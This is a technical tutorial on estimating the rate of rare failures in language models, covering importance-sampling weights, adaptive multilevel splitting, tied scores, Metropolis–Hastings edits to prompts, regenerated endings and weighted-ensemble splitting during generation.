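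Some interfaces return only the most likely tokens at each position. If the least likely of 20 listed tokens has a probability of 0.0001, any unlisted token has a probability of at most 0.0001. Using zero for unlisted tokens gives a lower bound on the estimate that complete probabilities would have given, and using 0.0001 gives an upper bound. These bounds can be far apart because an unlisted token's true probability might be 10⁻⁹, and rare failures are likely to contain such tokens.

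A service that hides a model's reasoning also withholds the probabilities of the reasoning tokens, which the weight should include. The provider may also change the model during the evaluation. *Stochastic CHAOS* notes that providers can release a new version under an old name without announcing it, and that OpenAI returns an identifier to help users track such changes. Without one, an evaluator may not notice that some probabilities in an estimate come from a different model.

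The biased chains in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* can work through an interface that doesn't return probabilities, as long as the interface can continue a partial response.

### Replies from tools and people

An agent's transcript also contains text that no language model under the evaluator's control wrote, such as search results, error messages and replies from people. Nobody knows the probability of a particular reply from a colleague, but the weight often doesn't require it. Let hₜ be the transcript before the model's message yₜ, and let e(oₜ | hₜ, yₜ) be the probability of the reply oₜ. The weight of the whole transcript is

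w = ∏ₜ [ p(yₜ | hₜ) · e(oₜ | hₜ, yₜ) ] / [ q(yₜ | hₜ) · e(oₜ | hₜ, yₜ) ] = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | hₜ) / q(yₜ | hₜ)

As with a simulated user, the unknown terms cancel if the replies depend only on the transcript and not on which model wrote it, even if the replies are random.

The environment's probabilities don't cancel in the weight if the evaluator changes the environment to provoke failures. Suppose a database normally times out on 1% of calls, and the evaluator raises this to 50%. Each timeout then multiplies the weight by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each successful call multiplies it by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the real timeout rate is uncertain by a factor of two, so is the weight of any transcript whose failure followed a single timeout.

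Cancellation can also fail by accident. A steered model may respond more slowly and cause more timeouts, even when it writes the same text. If the agent calls a second copy of itself and the steering affects both copies, the weight should also include the second copy's tokens. If one run deletes a file that the next run needs, the runs are no longer independent draws from the same environment.

### Checking that the weights average one

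A basic test uses all the weights, whether or not the responses failed. If the proposal can produce everything the original model can, then

E[w(s)] = Σ q(s) · p(s)/q(s) = Σ p(s) = 1

If the average weight is well below one, the proposal may leave out part of the original distribution. If it is well above one, the denominators may be too small, as happens when the engine reports probabilities from before truncation.

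Correct weights can also have a sample average far from one. In the earlier 500-token example, the log-weights had a variance of 5, which gives the average of 10,000 weights a standard error of about 0.12. An error of 22% would therefore be hard to tell from chance. If the variance were 25, half of the expected value would come from draws that occur about three times in ten million. The average of 10,000 weights would then typically be around 0.1, even if every probability were exact.

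The mismatch between engines also has heavy tails. Yu and colleagues compared the odds that the two engines gave each token sampled from a trained mixture-of-experts model. The ratio of these odds had a mean of about 7, but its square had a mean of 9.2 million. Tokens with a probability ratio above one accounted for 99.96% of the variance in that ratio. A sample that misses the most extreme tokens gives a misleading average.

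The test also barely detects errors in the weights that matter most, those of the failing responses, because correctly weighted failures contribute only μ to the average. If the failure rate is one in a million and every failing response has a weight 100 times too large, the expected average rises from 1 to about 1.0001.

A sharper check is to turn off the steering, which makes the proposal the original model. Every weight should then equal one. If the denominators come from the sampling engine and the numerators from the scoring engine, a few hundred responses can reveal a systematic error or faulty tokenization. The check can't reveal an error that the numerator and denominator share. For example, if both are computed from raw logits, every weight equals one even when top-p decoding has excluded some tokens from sampling. The check also covers only ordinary responses, and numerical errors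 may be larger in the unusual text that a steered model writes.

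## Splitting: levels, particles and the proof of unbiasedness

Splitting copies the samples closest to failure instead of altering the input distribution, so it needs neither a proposal nor importance weights. The evaluator has to supply a score that measures how close an input is to failure.

Splitting comes from physics. Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, in *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities*, quote Kahn and Harris's 1951 description of its use in simulating particle transmission. When a particle enters a more important region, the program splits it into two, gives each copy half the original weight, and simulates the copies independently from then on. The total weight stays the same, so splitting puts more computation into particles in important regions without changing the expected result.

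Kahn and Harris's particles move through time. In *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001), Au and Beck applied the same idea to problems that don't involve time, such as whether a structure with random properties fails. They didn't connect their method to splitting, and according to Guyader, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber in *Simulation and Estimation of Extreme Quantiles and Extreme Probabilities* (2011), researchers in rare-event simulation overlooked it for this reason.

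Both methods need levels, the score thresholds at which the program discards and copies samples. The evaluator may not know enough about the system to place them well. *Adaptive Particle Techniques and Rare Event Estimation* (Cérou and Guyader, 2007) therefore lets the program set the levels during the run, an approach now called adaptive multilevel splitting.

### A product of larger probabilities

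Suppose a model at temperature 0 fails when it outputs a certain token. A natural score S is that token's logit minus the highest other logit, so the model fails when S is at least zero. Choose levels L₁ < L₂ < … < Lₘ = 0. An input that passes one level has also passed all the lower ones, so the failure rate is

μ = P(S ≥ L₁) · P(S ≥ L₂ | S ≥ L₁) · … · P(S ≥ Lₘ | S ≥ Lₘ₋₁)

A rate of one in a million can be a product of six factors of 0.1, and 1,000 samples are enough to estimate each factor to within about 10%. The difficulty is drawing from the conditional distributions, such as the distribution of inputs that have already passed L₄. Splitting does this with a population of N samples, called particles:

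1. The program draws N inputs from the input distribution and runs the model on each to get its score.
2. It ranks the particles by score and sets the next level, or uses one that the evaluator fixed in advance.
3. It discards the particles below the level and records the share that survives.
4. It replaces the discarded particles with copies of randomly chosen survivors.
5. It moves the copies by making random changes to them, and undoes any change that would take a particle below the level.
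6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until the level reaches the failure threshold, then multiplies the recorded shares.

Without step 5, the population would soon consist of many copies of a few inputs. The random changes must preserve the input distribution. For example, if the inputs are standard normal variables, Guyader and colleagues replace x with (x + σW)/√(1 + σ²), where W is a fresh standard normal variable. The result is also standard normal, and undoing any change that takes an input below the level preserves the conditional distribution above it. A small σ leaves each copy close to its original, but a large σ makes the program undo nearly every change. Guyader and colleagues suggest reducing σ if the program keeps fewer than about 20% of changes.

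In the older form of splitting, every survivor gets a fixed number of copies. If a tenth of the particles pass each level and each survivor becomes 20 particles, the expected population doubles at every level and is 64 times as large after six. If each survivor becomes five, the population tends to die out. Glasserman and colleagues find that the number of copies is best chosen so that, on average, one of a survivor's copies reaches the next level. Keeping N constant, as in the steps above, prevents both growth and dying out.

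### Fixed levels

If the evaluator fixes the levels before the run, the estimate is unbiased for any number of particles. The proof extends Kahn and Harris's rule about weights.

Each of the N initial particles has weight 1/N, so the expected total weight of the particles in any set of inputs is the probability of that set. If M particles pass the first level, each survivor accounts for N/M particles on average after copying, including itself. Multiplying every weight by M/N keeps the expected total weight of those particles equal to the survivor's original weight. The expected weight in any set of inputs above the level is therefore still the probability of that set. Moves that preserve the conditional distribution above the level don't change these expected weights. The same argument applies at every later level, so the expected total weight that reaches the failure threshold is μ. That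 total weight is the product of the shares of particles that survive each level, which is the estimate.

The proof holds however far the moves take a particle. The estimate is unbiased even if the program skips the moves, but it is then useless. With 1,000 particles and a failure rate of one in a million, a run without moves can reach a failure only if one of its initial inputs is a failure. At least 99.9% of runs therefore return zero, and because the estimate is unbiased, the rest must average at least 1,000 times the true rate.

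Slow moves cause a milder form of the same problem. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 belongs to a group that the moves can neither enter nor leave, and this group accounts for 8 × 10⁻⁷ of a total failure rate of 10⁻⁶. About 90% of runs with 1,000 particles start without a prompt from the group, so they estimate only the remaining 2 × 10⁻⁷, a fifth of the true rate. Because the estimator is unbiased, the other runs must average about 8.6 times the true rate.

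### Levels set by the particles

If a fixed level is too far above the previous one, no particle may reach it, and the estimate is then zero. The usual remedy is to set each level at a quantile of the current scores, so that a chosen share of the particles survives. *Sequential Monte Carlo for rare event estimation* (Cérou, del Moral and colleagues, 2012) develops this version for problems without a time dimension. The unbiasedness proof for fixed levels doesn't apply to this version, because the same particles determine both the level and which of them survive.

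Guyader and colleagues report that the bias of this version shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The estimate's standard deviation shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√N, so the bias matters little with many particles. In *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, Cérou and Guyader (2014) prove that the estimate converges to the true probability and is as precise as one with optimally placed fixed levels.

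Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, prove that an adaptive estimate can be exactly unbiased no matter how many particles the program discards per round. They prove this for an idealized case in which no two particles have the same score and every replacement is an independent draw from the conditional distribution.

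In that ideal case, a small difference in how the program sets the level can decide whether the estimate is biased. Suppose 100 of 1,000 particles survive each round. If the program sets the level at the highest score among the discarded particles, as Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset do, multiplying the estimate by 0.1 each round gives no bias. If it uses the lowest score among the survivors instead, the level is slightly higher, and each round makes the estimate about 1% too high on average, which adds up to about 5% over five rounds.

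In practice, the replacements come from a limited number of moves. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset note that this introduces a bias and correlations between particles, which vanish only as the number of moves grows without limit. An evaluator who wants an exact guarantee of unbiasedness can use an adaptive run to find good levels, then freeze them and restart with fresh particles. Given the first run, the levels are fixed, so the proof for fixed levels applies even if the moves mix slowly. Freezing a proposal before the final importance sampling run works for the same reason.

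### Removing one particle at a time

Guyader and colleagues take adaptive levels to the extreme. In each round their program discards only the lowest particle, sets the level at its score, and replaces it with a moved copy of one of the others. If M is the number of removals before every particle has reached the failure threshold, the estimate is

μ̂ = (1 − 1/N)ᴹ

Each removal lowers the remaining probability by a factor of about 1 − 1/N. On a logarithmic scale these steps average 1/N, and the distance from 1 down to μ is −log μ, so a run takes about −N log μ removals. In the ideal case, Guyader and colleagues prove that M has exactly a Poisson distribution with that mean. For a Poisson variable with mean λ, the average of (1 − 1/N)ᴹ is e^(−λ/N). With λ = −N log μ, this equals μ, so the estimate is unbiased for any N. Its relative error is

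√(μ^(−1/N) − 1) ≈ √(−log μ / N)

The only property of the score that this proof uses is its continuous distribution, which rules out ties. The size of the gaps between scores doesn't affect the result, because the algorithm uses only their order. A misleading order doesn't affect it either, because the ideal case assumes perfect replacements.

With 1,000 particles and a failure rate of one in a million, splitting removes about 13,800 particles on average, and the estimate has a relative error of 11.8%. An approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.79 to 1.27 times the estimate. If every replacement takes ten moves and each move takes one model call, the total is about 139,000 calls, including the 1,000 for the initial particles. Plain sampling needs about 72 million calls for the same precision.

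The advantage grows as failures become rarer. At a failure rate of one in a billion, splitting with the same 1,000 particles needs about 208,000 calls for a relative error of 14.5%, while plain sampling needs about 48 billion.

But removing one particle at a time is slow, because each replacement depends on the one before. If a model call takes one second, 138,000 successive calls take 38 hours. Discarding more particles per round lets the program move many copies at once. The table uses Guyader and colleagues' variance formula for quantile levels on the same example, assuming perfect replacements and ten moves per copy.

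| Discarded per round | Rounds of copying | Model calls with 1,000 particles | Relative error | Model calls for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One particle | 13,800 | 139,000 | 11.8% | 193,000 |
| 10% | 131 | 132,000 | 12.1% | 192,000 |
| 50% | 19 | 96,000 | 14.1% | 191,000 |
| 90% | 5 | 46,000 | 23.2% | 248,000 |

Discarding up to half of the particles per round barely reduces efficiency and cuts the number of rounds from thousands to a few dozen or fewer. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset find that removing a single particle per round is optimal, but the gain is too small here to justify the longer running time.

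Running several small populations in parallel also saves time. For the ideal case, *Moving Particles* (2014) gives an unbiased estimator that pools K runs of N particles each by adding up their removals and replacing N with KN. A hundred runs of ten particles are then as precise as one run of 1,000, and each takes only about 138 removals. In practice, every copy in such a run starts from one of only nine other particles, so the result probably depends more on good moves.

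### What the ideal figure leaves out

The figure of 139,000 calls assumes that ten moves turn a copy into an independent draw. Guyader and colleagues tested their method on a watermark detector, a program that checks files for a hidden mark, and estimated how often it would find a mark in an unmarked file. The true rate was 4.7 × 10⁻¹¹. With 20 moves per replacement, the scatter over 100 runs matched the formula with as few as ten particles. They attribute this match to the problem being unusually regular, with 20 independent normal variables as inputs and a score that varied smoothly. They expect other problems to be less favorable.

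If a replacement takes 100 moves instead of ten, the example requires 1.4 million calls. That is still far fewer than the 72 million for plain sampling, which needs fewer calls only above about 5,200 moves per replacement. The greater danger is using ten moves when thousands are necessary. The final particles in the example descend from only about 70 of the original 1,000. Perfect moves would make the final particles independent of those ancestors, but after poor moves they still resemble them.

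How well the moves work also depends on the score. If some failures can be reached only through low-scoring inputs, the program discards those inputs early and may never find the failures. *Subset sampling method*, part of the documentation for the uncertainty analysis library OpenTURNS, warns of known cases in which subset simulation doesn't converge to the true failure probability.

Splitting also needs a gradual path to failure. Tuffin describes a system of components that break rarely but are repaired quickly. Whenever a component is broken, the next event is almost certainly a repair, so the chance of reaching the next level is tiny wherever the evaluator puts the levels. Neither splitting nor importance sampling works on ARC's hash example, in which nothing shows whether one input is closer to failure than another.

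The ideal figure also rules out ties, which are common with text.

*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2015) gives a result that holds well beyond the ideal case, for processes that unfold in random steps. The algorithm copies a path that passes the level, up to the point where it does so, and simulates the rest afresh. If ties are treated carefully, the estimate is unbiased for any score and any number of particles, even though the levels are adaptive. The theorem applies to text generation, which is such a process, but not to trial moves that change a finished prompt, so it doesn't remove the bias from slow moves over prompts.

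In experiments with different scores, the confidence intervals for the same probability sometimes did not overlap unless there were many runs. Researchers call this apparent bias. As with importance sampling, rare runs with very high values can contribute much of the average.

### An early test on neural networks

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applied splitting to small networks with numerical inputs, years before anyone used it on language models. The paper estimated how common failing inputs are, whereas most earlier work on verifying networks had checked only whether one exists.

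The first test used a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network was supposed to satisfy 500 properties, and exact methods had already shown that 172 of them could be violated. Splitting found a violation of all 172. Plain sampling missed the eight rarest, even with 10 billion draws per property. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling.

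These runs used 10,000 particles, kept 10% of them per round, and made 1,000 moves per particle, so each round took 10 million evaluations of the network. Estimating a failure rate of one in a million took about 50 million evaluations. Plain sampling would need about 185 million to match the precision that splitting would have with perfect moves, so even in that case the saving is less than fourfold. The saving is much larger for rarer events, but these settings would require an impractical number of evaluations with a large language model.

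Webb and colleagues then tested image classifiers by adding random noise to a picture and estimating how often the predicted label changed. Splitting agreed closely with plain sampling where plain sampling was feasible. For a network trained on handwritten digits, 250 moves gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. Color images, which have about four times as many input values, required more moves, especially for rare failures. For the largest network, which had about two million parameters, splitting with 300 particles took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate, compared with about an hour for five million plain samples.

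The estimates also showed that when a digit classifier was trained to withstand small amounts of noise, its robustness to the largest amount tested began to decline after about 20 passes through the data. A yes-or-no test would not have detected this decline.

On the collision network, keeping 25% or 50% of the particles per round instead of 10% made the estimates for rarer events more biased, even though the theory of the ideal case favors discarding few particles. Keeping more particles means more rounds, and Webb and colleagues attribute the bias to imperfect moves and to dependence between particles in successive rounds. The number of moves made little difference when 10% of the particles survived, but it mattered when more did.

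They also needed a stopping rule, because if a failure is impossible, adaptive levels can keep approaching the failure threshold forever without reaching it. Their program returns zero once the running estimate falls below a limit chosen in advance, which was e⁻²⁵⁰ in the training experiment. A zero doesn't prove that the true rate is below the limit, because the particles may have moved toward a part of the input space that contains no failures.

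## Splitting over prompts: tied scores and text edits

A particle can be a whole prompt, but prompts don't fit the ideal theory of adaptive splitting. Many prompts have the same score, and a text can't change by an arbitrarily small amount, as a normally distributed variable can. The evaluator therefore needs a different formula to handle ties, and moves that edit prompts without changing their distribution.

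### When particles tie

Ties are unavoidable if the score is a judge's grade from 0 to 10 or a count of broken rules. They also occur with logits if the engine stores them in BF16, which rounds every value between 16 and 32 to a multiple of 0.125. A copy also ties with its original if the program has rejected all of the copy's moves.

Suppose the score is 0 for 90% of prompts, 1 for 9% and 2 for 1%, and only a 2 is a failure. With 100 particles, about 90 score 0 at the start. The program removes these one at a time, replaces each with a prompt that scores above 0, and multiplies the estimate by 0.99 each time. Nine in ten of the prompts above 0 score 1, so about 90 particles now score 1, and the program replaces those the same way with prompts that score 2. After about 180 removals, every particle scores 2. The estimate is 0.99¹⁸⁰, or about 0.16, but the true failure rate is 0.01.

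The factor of 0.99 assumes that all scores are different. If they were, some replacements would land just above the particle they replace and soon have to be removed too, so getting past the lowest 90% of the distribution would take about 230 removals. With ties, every replacement scores above the tied value, so 90 removals are enough and the estimate stays too high. Adding particles doesn't fix this, because the estimate then converges to e^(−1.8), or about 0.165.

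The fix is to remove all particles tied for the lowest score together and multiply the estimate by the share that survives. In the example, about 10 of 100 particles survive each of the two rounds, which gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Walter (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables*, proves that this estimator is unbiased if the replacements are perfect. The same rule works whether or not ties occur, because the surviving share is 0.99 when a single particle is lowest.

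The program can also accept replacements that tie with the removed particle. The uncorrected formula then underestimates the failure rate. The example takes about 1,800 replacements, so the formula gives 0.99¹⁸⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸. Walter's correction multiplies the estimate by (N − 1)/(N − 1 + r) for each score value, where r is the number of removals at that value. Another of Walter's estimators breaks ties by giving each particle a random number between 0 and 1. A tied replacement counts toward the usual formula only if its number is higher than the one before.

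| Rule, with 100 particles | Replacements | Typical estimate (true value 0.01) | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement must score higher, factor 0.99 each | 180 | 0.16 | not meaningful |
| Replacement must score higher, surviving share | 180 | 0.01 | 43% |
| Replacement may tie, factor 0.99 each | 1,800 | 10⁻⁸ | not meaningful |
| Replacement may tie, Walter's correction | 1,800 | 0.01 | 13.5% |
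| Replacement may tie, random tie-breaking | 1,800 | 0.01 | 22% |

Allowing ties reduces the variance to about a tenth but takes ten times as many replacements, so neither approach is clearly more efficient. They differ more when few particles score above a tied value. If only one prompt in 1,000 scores higher and the program has 1,000 particles, requiring a higher score leaves no survivors in 37% of runs, and the estimate in those runs is zero. Allowing ties avoids these zeros but may need a very large number of replacements.

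Ties can stop a level set at a quantile from rising. If more than 90% of the particles share the lowest score, a level meant to keep the top 10% falls on that score. Every particle then meets the level, so the program discards none of them. For a score with a few known values, the evaluator can avoid these problems by fixing a level at each value before the run. The estimate is still unbiased when scores tie, because the proof for fixed levels doesn't require them to differ.

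### A test on logic puzzles

Botev and Kroese (2010), in *Efficient Monte Carlo simulation via the generalized splitting method*, tested splitting on a discrete problem with 75 true-or-false variables and 325 conditions. The score is the number of conditions an assignment satisfies. A random assignment satisfies all 325 with probability about 6 × 10⁻²⁰.

Their method moves each survivor several times and keeps every assignment along the way as a particle. They set 31 levels between 285 and 325 adaptively in a pilot run, then kept them fixed in the main run. With 2.8 million samples, including the pilot, they estimated that 2,310 assignments solve the puzzle, with a relative error of 5.8%. Plain sampling would need about 5 × 10²¹ samples for the same precision. Their best later estimate is 2,258.

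This is strong evidence that splitting can work on discrete inputs with heavily tied scores, but the same procedure would take a lot of compute with a language model. Each sample here is a sweep that redraws all 75 variables in turn, and each redraw checks whether the opposite value would keep the score above the level. The whole test therefore took about 200 million score evaluations. A token has tens of thousands of possible values instead of two, so checking all of them at every position is infeasible.

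On the same puzzle, Walter got a relative error of about 18% from 1,000 particles and 170,000 replacements by allowing ties and correcting for them. Replacing the count with a smooth score should in theory have given an error of about 12%, but it gave 33% in practice. Walter concludes that smoothing a score can make good replacements harder to generate. An evaluator with a usable graded score therefore doesn't need to make it continuous just to avoid ties.

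Botev and Kroese also report that their adaptive version showed some bias on large problems when they used it alone, and that the error estimated from repeated runs seemed too low. They recommend using it only for pilot runs.

### Editing tokens

If the evaluator can compute the probability p(x) of any prompt, almost any edit can serve as a move. At level L, the particles should follow the input distribution restricted to prompts that score at least L:

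π(x) = p(x) / P(S ≥ L) if S(x) ≥ L, and 0 otherwise

The program rejects a suggested prompt x′ if it scores below L. Otherwise it applies the Metropolis–Hastings rule from the random walk through prompts, with p in place of q and φ again the probability of each suggestion:

r = p(x′) φ(x | x′) / ( p(x) φ(x′ | x) )

The unknown P(S ≥ L) and the unknown constant from a filter both cancel. The rule preserves π because moves between any two prompts x and x′ occur at the same rate in both directions, proportional to the smaller of p(x) φ(x′ | x) and p(x′) φ(x | x′).

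The simplest edit picks a random position and draws a replacement uniformly from the vocabulary. The edit and its reverse are then equally likely to be suggested, so r is p(x′)/p(x). If a user model assigns the old prompt a probability of 4 × 10⁻³⁰ and the new one 10⁻³⁰, the program accepts the edit a quarter of the time. When tokens are independent, the edit changes only one factor of p, and the others cancel in r. Wu and Hilton use this shortcut in their random walk, which replaces the level test with a factor that depends on the target's logit. If the program instead draws the replacement from that position's own distribution, r is 1 and only the level test remains.

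To change a prompt's length, the program must insert or delete tokens. Suppose it tries both equally often, inserts a token v with probability h(v) at a random gap, and deletes a random token. A prompt of n tokens has n + 1 gaps, and the prompt after an insertion has n + 1 tokens to delete, so these counts cancel in r. For an insertion of v, r is p(x′)/(p(x) h(v)), and for a deletion of v, it is p(x′) h(v)/p(x).

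The evaluator can save model calls by checking the probability ratio before the level, so that only candidates that pass the first check go through the model under test. The order doesn't affect the result, because a move has to pass both checks.

A single edit changes very little, so ten moves can't turn a copy into an independent prompt. In a 30-token prompt, it takes about 120 edits at random positions to reach every token at least once, and rejected moves raise the number needed further. At a failure rate of one in a million, splitting with 120 moves per replacement still takes far less compute than plain sampling.

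If the model draws its responses at random, a particle has to include the response as well as the prompt. The program draws a new response for each candidate prompt, and the response's probability cancels from r. The program must keep the score of the stored response. If it drew new responses for the survivors without testing them against the level, some particles would fall below it, but the estimate would still count them as having passed.

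### Regenerating the ending

Some generators can continue a partial prompt but don't report probabilities. The program can then cut the prompt at a random point and let the generator write a new ending, as in the chains of edited responses. Call the kept part a, the old ending b and the new ending b′, and let the old and new prompts have n and n′ tokens, including the end marker. The program chooses each of the n cutting points with probability 1/n. The acceptance ratio is

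r = [ p(a) p(b′ | a) · p(b | a)/n′ ] / [ p(a) p(b | a) · p(b′ | a)/n ] = n/n′

All the text probabilities cancel, leaving the ratio of the old prompt's length to the new one's. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* derives this ratio for its biased chains, and splitting again replaces the bias with the level test. If the new prompt passes the level, the program accepts a change from 40 tokens to 50 with probability 0.8 and always accepts a change from 50 to 40.

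A program that omits this correction visits long prompts too often and short ones too rarely, by a factor proportional to length. If failing prompts tend to be long, the estimate will be too high. The evaluator can avoid needing the correction by drawing the cutting point from a fixed range, such as 1 to 200, and leaving the prompt unchanged if the point lies beyond the prompt's end.

The cancellation requires the new ending to be drawn from the generator's own distribution of endings for that beginning. A service that writes a private plan first may violate this condition, because when it is given half a prompt, it may write a new plan that would rarely have led to that half. A template that combines a task with a tone of voice can cause a similar error. If the generator chooses the two independently, the program can redraw the task and keep the tone. If the tone depends on the task, the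 program has to redraw both.

The start of a prompt rarely changes under this move. In a 40-token prompt, only one cut in ten falls within the first four tokens, and the resulting prompt is then almost entirely new. If one prompt in 10,000 reaches the current level, its chance of passing is close to 1 in 10,000. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* suggests using models that fill in the middle of a text as a remedy, but doesn't test them. With such a model, the acceptance ratio would again include the probabilities.

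### Changing the generator's random numbers

A program that generates prompts turns a list of random numbers into text. Splitting can edit this list instead of the text. L'Ecuyer, Botev and Kroese describe generalized splitting this way, with a state that contains a value for every random variable in the simulation.

Suppose the list contains 1,000 independent numbers between 0 and 1, and any the generator doesn't need go unused. Every list is equally likely, so the program can replace a few numbers with new ones and accept the change whenever the resulting prompt passes the level, without computing p(x) or correcting for length. The method also works with a private plan, because the list includes the numbers that produced the plan.

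A small change to the numbers can make a large change to the text. A slight shift in one number usually selects the same token as before, and the prompt stays the same. But if it selects a different token, the later numbers apply to different probabilities and may produce quite different words, so the move resembles regenerating the ending.

The evaluator needs access to the individual random numbers. A single seed for the whole run isn't enough, because changing the seed gives an unrelated prompt. The generator must also reproduce the same text from the same numbers, which can fail if rounding depends on the other prompts in the batch.

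### Moves that distort the distribution

If we let a language model paraphrase each particle and keep every paraphrase that passes the level, the resulting prompts read naturally but follow an unknown distribution. Repeated paraphrasing may make prompts longer, more polite or more formal, whatever the input distribution was.

For example, suppose 20% of the prompts at some level are formal and 80% are casual. In each step, the paraphraser turns 40% of casual prompts formal but only 10% of formal prompts casual. After many steps, 80% of the particles are formal. If 12% of formal prompts and 6% of casual ones pass the next level, the program measures a surviving share of 10.8%, which is 1.5 times the correct 7.2%. An error of that size at each of six levels makes the final estimate 1.5⁶, or about 11, times the correct value.

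Fixed levels don't prevent this error, because the proof of unbiasedness requires each move to preserve the distribution above the level. More steps per copy reduce the error when the moves are valid, but with free paraphrasing they bring the particles closer to the wrong distribution. Adding particles then reduces the variance of the estimate but not its bias, and the evaluator may not know whether the estimate is too high or too low.

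A less obvious flaw of filling in masked words is that the model's predictions may be inconsistent with one another. A masked language model predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides, so a program could hide and redraw one word after another. This preserves a distribution if all the predictions are conditional probabilities of that distribution, but with a neural network that isn't guaranteed. Suppose two-word prompts combine "hot" or "cold" with "tea" or "ice". Given the noun, the model picks the matching adjective 90% of the time, but given the adjective, it picks each noun half the time. No distribution has both properties, because if the adjective doesn't help predict the noun, the noun can't help predict the adjective. As a result, 90% of the pairs match just after the program redraws the adjective, but only 50% match just after it redraws the noun.

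Even a consistent model would preserve its own distribution instead of the evaluator's. If the evaluator can compute p(x), they can use either kind of model to suggest changes and then apply the acceptance rule. For a masked word, φ is the model's probability for the new word, and the reverse probability is its probability for the old word in the same place. For a paraphrase, the program has to compute the probability that the paraphraser would turn the new prompt back into the exact old one. When that probability is tiny, as it often is, the program rejects most paraphrases.

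A paraphraser can also be part of the input distribution, as when the evaluator defines a test prompt as a random paraphrase of a random original. The program can then validly regenerate a prompt by drawing another paraphrase of the same original, but not by paraphrasing the latest paraphrase.

### Failures without a partial signal

Valid moves are of little use if all non-failing prompts get the same score. Suppose this is the case, and a model fails only when the prompt contains one exact phrase. Then there is only one level to pass, and its probability is the failure rate μ. Until a particle finds the phrase, the moves only preserve the input distribution, so splitting is plain sampling with correlated samples, and each visited prompt has probability μ of being a failure. The chance of finding a failure among T visited prompts is at most Tμ, which is almost exactly the chance with T independent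 draws when Tμ is small.

Botev and Kroese's coin-tossing test shows how much a partial signal can help. They estimated the probability that 20 fair coins all land heads, about one in a million, using the number of heads as the score. With about a million samples, the estimate had a relative error of 3%. If the score had recorded only whether all 20 coins were heads, a million samples would have contained about one success.

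The way the program moved its copies also mattered. With 60 coins, the method that keeps every step of each run still gave an error of 4%. A version that restarted every copy from the same survivor and moved each copy only once lost all its copies before the last level.

A score can also vary for reasons unrelated to the failure. Such a score is acceptable in the ideal theory, which assumes perfect replacements, but in practice the edits must still produce the phrase. If the score rises with the prompt's length, each level selects longer prompts that are no closer to containing the phrase. The population's scores rise steadily, so the run may look successful until the last level.

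Yang and colleagues point out that training a model to provide the missing score is itself a rare-event problem, because ordinary runs produce only about one failure per 1/μ attempts. The evaluator needs other information about what leads to the failure, such as internal activations that respond to parts of the phrase.

### Isolated groups of failing prompts

Failing prompts may also form groups that small edits can't connect. An English prompt and its Welsh translation might both trigger a failure, but changing one into the other word by word produces mixed-language sentences that are extremely unlikely under the input distribution. Once the level is high enough to separate the groups, each group's final share of the particles depends on how many it had at that point.

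Suppose group j contains a share aⱼ of the prompts that pass this level and a share bⱼ of all failures. If N particles reach the level independently and everything afterwards works perfectly, the separation adds this amount to the squared relative error:

( Σⱼ bⱼ²/aⱼ − 1 ) / N

The expression in parentheses is the chi-square divergence between the two sets of shares, which also measures the dispersion of importance weights. If Welsh prompts make up 0.1% of the particles at the separating level but 80% of the failures, the divergence is about 639. With 1,000 particles, the relative error is at least 80%, and 37% of runs have no Welsh particle at all. The estimate from those runs will usually be about a fifth of the true rate. Reducing the relative error to 10% would take about 64,000 particles.

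More moves within each language can't reduce this error. The evaluator can use more particles, add moves that translate whole prompts under the acceptance rule, or estimate the failure rate separately for each language and add the results, weighted by each language's known share of prompts. The last two options require the evaluator to know that the two language groups exist.

### What each kind of access allows

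The guarantees depend on which moves the evaluator can make without changing the input distribution.

| Access to the input distribution | Valid moves | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of any prompt | Edits, masked words and paraphrases with the acceptance rule | Unbiased with fixed levels |
| Partial reruns | New endings or changed random numbers | Unbiased with fixed levels, without computing p(x) |
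| Finished prompts only | A completely new prompt | Unbiased, but no cheaper than plain sampling |
| A log of past prompts | Swapping one entry for another | Unbiased for the log only |

In the first two cases, if the evaluator sets the levels during the run, the estimate is no longer exactly unbiased. It then converges to the true rate only if the program handles ties correctly and the moves can reach all the relevant prompts. The variance depends on the score and the moves, and neither kind of access guarantees that it will be low.

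If the model under test is deterministic and prompt probabilities can be computed, the total probability of the different failing prompts that a run finds is a guaranteed lower bound on the failure rate, which provides an extra safeguard. Similarly, Botev and Kroese found 2,258 different solutions to their puzzle in ten runs, which proves that at least that many exist. For long prompts, the bound is usually far too low to be useful because each prompt has such a small probability.

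If the contractor supplies only finished prompts and one prompt in 100,000 reaches a given level, the evaluator needs about 100,000 new prompts to find one valid replacement at that level. The evaluator could use those prompts directly for a plain estimate of the failure rate.

When the prompts come from a log, the program can swap a particle for a similar entry and correct for any difference between the probabilities of proposing each entry from the other. It can't use a paraphrase that isn't in the log, because that paraphrase has probability zero. The number of model runs that splitting can save is also limited, because running a deterministic model once on each entry gives the exact failure rate for the log.

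## Splitting while text is being generated

A language model writes one token at a time, so a program can copy an unfinished text and have the model complete each copy. The copies diverge because the model samples their next tokens independently. This kind of splitting requires only a generator that can continue an unfinished text, without edits to finished prompts or an acceptance rule.

### Copying and dropping partial responses

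Liu and colleagues adapt Weighted Ensemble, an algorithm that Huber and Kim introduced in 1996 for simulating how proteins bind to each other. Each particle is a partial response to a fixed prompt and carries a weight. The program proceeds as follows:

1. It starts N empty responses, each with weight 1/N.
2. The original model extends every response by a few tokens. The weights stay the same.
3. The program sorts the partial responses into groups, for example by score.
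4. It gives each occupied group b a number of places n_b, at least one, so that the places add up to N.
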